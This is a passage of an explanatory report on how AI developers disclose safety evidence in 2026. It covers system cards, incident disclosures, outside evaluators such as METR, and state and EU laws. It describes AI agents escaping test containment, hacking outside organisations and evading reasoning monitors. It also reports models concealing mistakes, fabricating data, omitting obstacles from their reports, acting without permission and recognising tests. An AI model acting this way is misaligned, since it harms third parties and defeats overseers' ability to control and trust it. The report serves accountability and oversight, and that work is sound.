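Both statements can be true. If an overall score averages 20 behaviours, and one of them rises from 1% to 7% while the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 0.3 percentage points, even though that behaviour is now seven times as common. Whether this matters depends on the behaviour. Undermining safety research is especially worrying because developers rely on that research to find other problems.

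Simula's researchers considered this the clearest example of Anthropic presenting the model more favourably than the evidence justified. But Simula found the bad results because Anthropic had published them, so the problem was one of emphasis, which is less serious than leaving them out. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test answers that had leaked into training data. However, Anthropic had stopped giving some details about those leaks.

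Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. An outside tester could have mistaken the reduced performance for a limit of the model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised its description of its safeguards for AI development work, apparently the ones Simula meant, two days after publication. In the revised description, the safeguards switch to an Opus model instead. The changelog at least let readers see that the card had changed.

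### Newer reports from OpenAI and Google

A small change in a high score can also hide a large change in the failure rate. *GPT 5.5*, a blogger's reading of OpenAI's April 2026 card, points out that the model's score for resisting hidden malicious instructions fell from 99.8% to 96.3%. The failure rate therefore rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not say exactly what the test measured, and the earlier score of 99.8% suggests that it may have been too easy. In the same card, OpenAI called its safeguards its "strongest set" so far. That claim is consistent with the lower score, because those safeguards were meant to stop users from misusing the model, while hidden instructions are a way for other people to attack the user.

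In November 2026 OpenAI put more of the bad news about GPT-6.2 near the beginning of its safety report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with plainly reporting that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, a problem it partly fixed. OpenAI also disclosed that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

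This openness makes the card more trustworthy, but the results weaken some of its other evidence. OpenAI reported that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. If a model can recognise a test, it might behave better during it than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaved differently, but readers can no longer assume that it behaved the same.

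Google's reports can be harder to follow because the company splits them up. Samadi, who read eight documents from four developers, found that Gemini 3 Pro's short model card stated that the model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels. The reasons were in a separate report, and more detail on the methods was in a supplement. Samadi preferred the structure of Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which described the risk without safeguards, then the safeguards, then the remaining risk. With that order, readers can judge separately whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguards work.

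Longer safety reports are still hard to compare. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (September 2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, along with supporting documents, and found that companies often ran different tests, or the same test under different conditions.

### Developers' reasons for leaving things out

Some omissions have good reasons. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, set out what it thought companies should publish about biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves detailed descriptions of how an attack might work, and detailed interpretations of the results, for trusted experts because they could help an attacker. This could explain part of what Stein-Perlman found missing, since a full account of why o3 could not help a novice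 might also describe which steps a novice finds hardest.

But security does not explain most of the gaps in the 2025 reports. In its guidelines, the Forum tells developers to publish human scores on the same test and one sample question with anything dangerous removed. None of the three reports included a sample question, and Google DeepMind left out the human scores. Publishing the number of simulated networks that Opus 4 broke into would not have helped attackers either. The Forum also notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. If the claim is true, publishing the evidence should be less risky.

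Commercial secrecy is a better explanation for missing details about elicitation, because the techniques that bring out a model's best performance are valuable to competitors. These techniques could also help people misuse the model. Many of the experts the Forum consulted still wanted developers to publish the details, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation, which would reveal very little. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the full details to an independent body, which could then state publicly whether the developer did the elicitation well.

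Developers can also say that the science is too young for fixed rules. This is a fair reason to weigh several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one cut-off score, and it probably explains some of the low marks for risk analysis. But a developer can still describe the results that would have worried it. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally. If nobody knows how test scores translate into real danger, the developer also has less reason to be confident that the danger is low.

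The security argument becomes stronger as developers rely more on safeguards, because attackers could immediately use a published list of successful jailbreaks. But it is a better reason to delay publication than to keep the list secret permanently. The Forum's guidelines allow developers to share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

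## Incidents and outside evaluators as checks on safety assurances

A close reader of a system card can find gaps in the developer's argument, but not faults in the developer's controls that the developer has also missed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each learned that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached the outside world from tests the companies believed were sealed off.

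### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

OpenAI had relied on isolation to keep the agents inside the test and on monitoring to catch any that misbehaved, but both failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Many of the key events happened between 7 and 13 July, and the public learned of the attack within about two weeks. But the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, and they had also breached a second company.

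OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic does the same in its own hacking tests to find out what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but without the public product's filters, containment is the only protection against a model under test. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments.

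### Anthropic's tests that were not offline

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, the machines were online without either company knowing.

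Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so there were three incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model attacked a company and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

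The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and found the three incidents the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed the incidents a week after it started looking, but nobody had looked for up to three months, and Anthropic might have gone on missing them if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

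Spot checks would probably not have helped much, because the six runs made up about 0.004% of the total. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, it would have needed to read about 55,000. A developer that samples its records and finds nothing wrong can therefore conclude little about rare events, although a single one can do serious damage.

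Anthropic's automated search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was in another set of tests that had been online, which the company discovered in August while assembling records to share with the non-profit evaluator METR. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September, about eight months after it happened. By then the company had also searched roughly 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found no other cases as severe as the four already known.

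Anthropic's larger search is stronger evidence than the July search, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the AI tools investigators had used to review agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. However, the larger search found all four known incidents again, so Anthropic's tools could at least recognise cases like those.

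### How Anthropic's account changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own behaviour. Claude had said it was in a simulation, and the company largely took this at face value. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real. This gave the company "cautious optimism", but it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

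The September assessment was much more critical. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence the models saw. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

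The encouraging example also looked weaker after the researchers reran the research model. It continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. According to the September account, Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

In June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low". It now says that the behaviour in the incidents was more severe than anything in its system cards, and that it had no warning of it from its checks before release. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the target was real. The June statement may have accurately summarised the tests Anthropic had run, but readers could not have known that those tests left out this situation.

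Anthropic has since added such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement, but the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to tell from the test what they would do on the real internet.

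Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have stopped the original incidents. The filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main ones. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes a system that detects attempts to leave a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Anthropic's review of recent tests also found other set-up faults that models had exploited, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

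### Actions on real websites and disabled filters

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

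In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). This is consistent with the September search, which had ruled out only other incidents of similar or worse severity, but anyone who remembered its result as "no other cases" would have been wrong.

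A safeguard can also fail without any model misbehaving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers another of Anthropic's own disclosures. The company had told the public that such filters protected its most capable models, but a configuration error had disabled them for these contractors. The error also disabled the logging, so the company had no list of suspicious conversations to review.

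Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people typed in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the people who had access, but it isn't evidence that the filters work, since they were off. The conclusion also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations, because people read fewer than 100 of the 133 million.

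### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI began publishing incident reports more systematically in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes six released on the 16th, all about models in training or evaluation. Some models had tried to conceal mistakes, and others had fabricated data or acted without permission. OpenAI also listed the kinds of incident it would disclose in future, including attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. It said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

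A month later OpenAI added four more cases, bringing its published total to 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them.

The delay mattered most to people outside the company. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could not have investigated the breach or warned anyone affected during those three months.

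### Failed assurances and candid companies

These events show that developers' beliefs about their own controls can be badly wrong. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents and would notice if they misbehaved, and Anthropic thought its tests were offline. There is no public evidence that either company was lying, but people cannot rely on even a sincere assurance if the company has not checked it. Anthropic admits that it could have checked the internet connections before the tests and reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards.

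Developers' published safety tests may have the same problem. Chan, relying on the same incidents, suspects that those tests "maybe have not been representative" of how companies use their models. System cards usually describe finished models with safeguards on, but these incidents mostly involved models in training or testing, often with safeguards off.

The disclosures can also be read in the companies' favour. Both companies published embarrassing facts, some of which outsiders would have struggled to find, since even the victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusions. A company has little reason to invent bad news about itself, so such admissions are easier to believe than reassurances. They are also some evidence that these two companies will publish at least part of the bad news they find.

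The companies deserve only limited credit for these disclosures. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI took responsibility for it, and companies can hardly keep an intrusion secret once they have warned the victims. Anthropic cites its incidents in support of its call to slow the development of frontier AI, so publishing them also helped Anthropic make its case. Each company also decided when to publish and how serious to make the incident sound.

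The two readings are compatible, because a company can have poor controls and still be candid about them. Readers can give more weight to the damaging facts in a disclosure than to the company's explanation of them. Most of what Anthropic reported in July about who had been attacked, and when, held up, but its more reassuring explanation held up only until September.

Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have published would be a mistake. Anthropic appeared to have had none until it searched for them.

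### METR's access at Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to internal records can look for such problems without waiting for the company to do so. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

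According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. But the company can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. In its announcement, Anthropic says it cannot share two kinds with the public: material that could help malicious actors, and commercially sensitive details, such as its computing power and training methods.

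Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Separately, it signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four hacking incidents. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also interview employees, who may share confidential information.

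METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what such access can add. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, including the risk from faster AI research. The public version of its August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

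The public sentence was not false, since it was consistent with the central estimate, but readers would have taken "not yet" to mean the company was fairly sure, when it was not. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No outsider could have identified this overclaim from the public report, because the evidence that contradicted its tone was in the private one.

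The wording matters because developers base decisions on whether models have crossed thresholds. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main assurance, that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR disputed a claim that could affect what the company does next, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

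### Conclusions without the evidence

METR published a second report the same day, on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

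METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check the assessment's conclusions for themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

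That right is valuable because readers at least learn how much they are missing, which they can't learn from an ordinary system card. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, so the redactions are a bigger problem for readers than they would be if the answer were clear-cut.

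Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology, met the same limit when he asked Anthropic for the full report in November. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

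Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title. He granted that Anthropic had grounds for not publishing the material, but said it had none for withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse a confidential reader than to refuse publication, although each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely.

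### Narrower reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI has given outside investigators less time and a narrower task. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records and did not pay them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and its other feedback led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

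The scope limited the investigators more than the redactions did. They looked mainly at one week in July, and their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry, and its plans to prevent another attack. They did not see the company's report before publication and could not vouch for it. They therefore provided an independent account of what the agents did, but not of why the company had failed to notice or whether its fixes would work.

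One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained in a comment that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. He wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues considered the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because six days of access is much better than none but far short of a full inquiry.

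According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also says that investigators in a full inquiry should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Only experiments like these can show what caused an agent's behaviour, since the records show just what it did.

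In October METR's *Updates* announced that a three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found weaknesses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that the company now monitors every evaluation of its most capable models (those at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra) and every run that trains them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Reviews like these can make models safer even when the public learns few details, but outsiders still have to take the company's word that the changes work.

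### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance to describe how much such reviews establish. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier developers and want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole.

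For a full audit, they want access to the model's internals, the training process, staff interviews, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Byrne's request is close to this arrangement, although he chairs a parliamentary committee and does not regulate the company.

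METR's position inside Anthropic seems to be a step towards the second level. METR has employee-like access and has already contradicted the company on an important point. But its published reviews have mostly examined particular risks or sections of a report, and Anthropic still decides what to redact. Even at the second level, an auditor could not rule out serious deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions change. METR's review shows why, because it covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out on 5 November, when the company had newer ones. A reader who assumed "low risk" still applied in November would be extending it to models METR had not judged.

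In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues argue more broadly for outside assessment, because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, more varied expertise, and far greater numbers than any company could employ. The report therefore supports legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, since companies can otherwise use their terms of service against them. Such researchers could have found problems in a public product, but only people with inside access could examine Anthropic's test environments.

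### Doubts about the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026, but Huo (2026) reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions about the field's science and independence remained open.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than the Gujarat auditors had, because its standard policy is not to take payment from developers for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can afford to turn down a developer's money. But METR still depends on developers, because it needs their permission to do its most valuable work.

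The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges thinks professional rules would probably disqualify an accountant with comparable ties from auditing a client.

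The point about authority is hard to dispute, because Anthropic invited METR in and its announcement doesn't commit the company to act on METR's findings. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they oversee, but they have legal powers. The social ties are harder to assess, because they give people a reason to be lenient but don't show that anyone has been.

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some evidence on whether an evaluator that depends on a developer for access will still criticise it. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and Anthropic planned to revise the public version in response. An evaluator that only wanted to please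 Anthropic is unlikely to have published that judgment, or the November finding about the early-warning threshold. But METR might criticise a weak argument and still hesitate over a finding that would end its access. Outsiders can't rule that out from reviews in which METR agreed that the overall risk was low.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against this kind of dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Three of the paper's many authors work for METR, which would be subject to these rules.

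Relying on a handful of organisations carries another risk. METR took part in the Hugging Face investigation, the reviews of Anthropic's reports and the tests of both companies' monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also drew on access at Google and Meta. This lets METR compare companies, which few others can do. But if its methods miss some kind of problem, that gap will affect most of the best outside evidence about the industry, and several favourable reviews will be little stronger evidence than one.

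Evaluators also become targets when they hold developers' secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Developers can cite such risks to limit access, sometimes with good reason. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test would let a second team check METR's conclusions, but to check those about the acceleration of research at Anthropic, the team would first need the company to show it the evidence.

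## Laws, lawsuits and investigations over safety statements

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, but governments don't need a developer's permission to act. Since January 2026, new laws have begun to penalise AI developers for false or missing statements about safety. Most of these laws still rely on the developer's own account, so they make false statements riskier but not much easier to detect.

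### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card.

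The law also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

A developer has to meet both conditions to use this exception. A developer that sincerely but wrongly told the public its tests were offline would meet the first, but to meet the second it would probably have to explain why it had not checked the connections. SB 53 is therefore stricter than the American rules on research misconduct, which excuse simple carelessness. The ban could also cover some selective reporting, because a true statement can still mislead.

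The law is also narrow because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the law.

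Before passing the bill, the legislature added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

### What California receives

The state mostly receives developers' own summaries. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but they are now confidential.

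Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only incidents in which someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but this does not count in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, and the developer judges first whether it does.

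Two provisions could give the state better evidence. The first requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could seek that version in a lawsuit. The second bars employers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for taking concerns to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

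Whistleblowers matter because insiders can know about problems long before outsiders do, as they did at Volkswagen and Bell Labs. But SB 53 protects only some of the people who might know. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, and most employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. New York also gives developers less time to report incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared the bills in 2025, put New York's deadline at 72 hours. Akerman, another law firm, notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its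 own framework.

Illinois will be the first state to require such a check. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also starts in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). After that, independent auditors must examine each large developer annually. The bill sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes a published summary and a redacted audit report for regulators.

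The state also receives the developer's own reports, including regular summaries of the risks from internal use and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

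The auditors will check only whether the developer did what its framework promised. Akerman compares this to securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure but does not decide which models are acceptable. The results may also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as audit results did in Gujarat.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities more direct access by letting the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models themselves, including through their source code. The Commission can also fine developers for giving it misleading information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission's AI Office has held its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

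| Law | When it applies | What the authority receives | How it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Incident reports and confidential risk summaries | No routine audit; whistleblowers and legal demands |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports; frameworks are public | No clear mechanism yet |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Incident reports, risk summaries and audit results | Annual independent audit |
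| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Documents and information on request | The Commission's own evaluation of the model |

The Commission's power to evaluate a model is still weaker than the FDA's routine access to drug trials, because the Commission has to decide what to ask for. Testing a finished model would also not show whether an earlier version escaped during training.

### The Midas Project's complaint

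In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegations are unusually easy to follow because the group compared a written promise with what OpenAI published.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI would assign the model a risk tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

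OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards assigned a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. That omission is notable because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. This may explain why OpenAI used the older categories, but not why the promised tiers were missing. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it could have complied with that part of its framework, but readers would have no way to tell whether it had.

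*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI had also rejected an earlier allegation, about GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog can find a missing assessment by reading the documents, but only the attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty under SB 53.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law can also cover conduct that breaks another law.

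The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies, while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If the state proves this, the case will show that a developer can be liable for a false assurance about testing, even of an unreleased model.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state had served the company with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint describes the company's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. But it also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI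 had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two figures may count different things, but the investigation apparently produced a total that the company had not disclosed publicly.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It said it takes misalignment seriously and had cooperated with Bonta's office. The fact that other companies have the same problem is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether its statements about its own testing were true.

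### The states' suits over ChatGPT

A month earlier, eight other states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate cases in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it does these things.

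OpenAI pointed to its protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders, and said that no system can be perfect. Florida had brought the first such case by a state in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes a similar allegation that the company falsely assured users the product was safe.

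These cases rely on ordinary consumer protection law, so the states don't have to show a risk of mass casualties. The sums can also be much larger than SB 53's penalties. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

### The federal investigation

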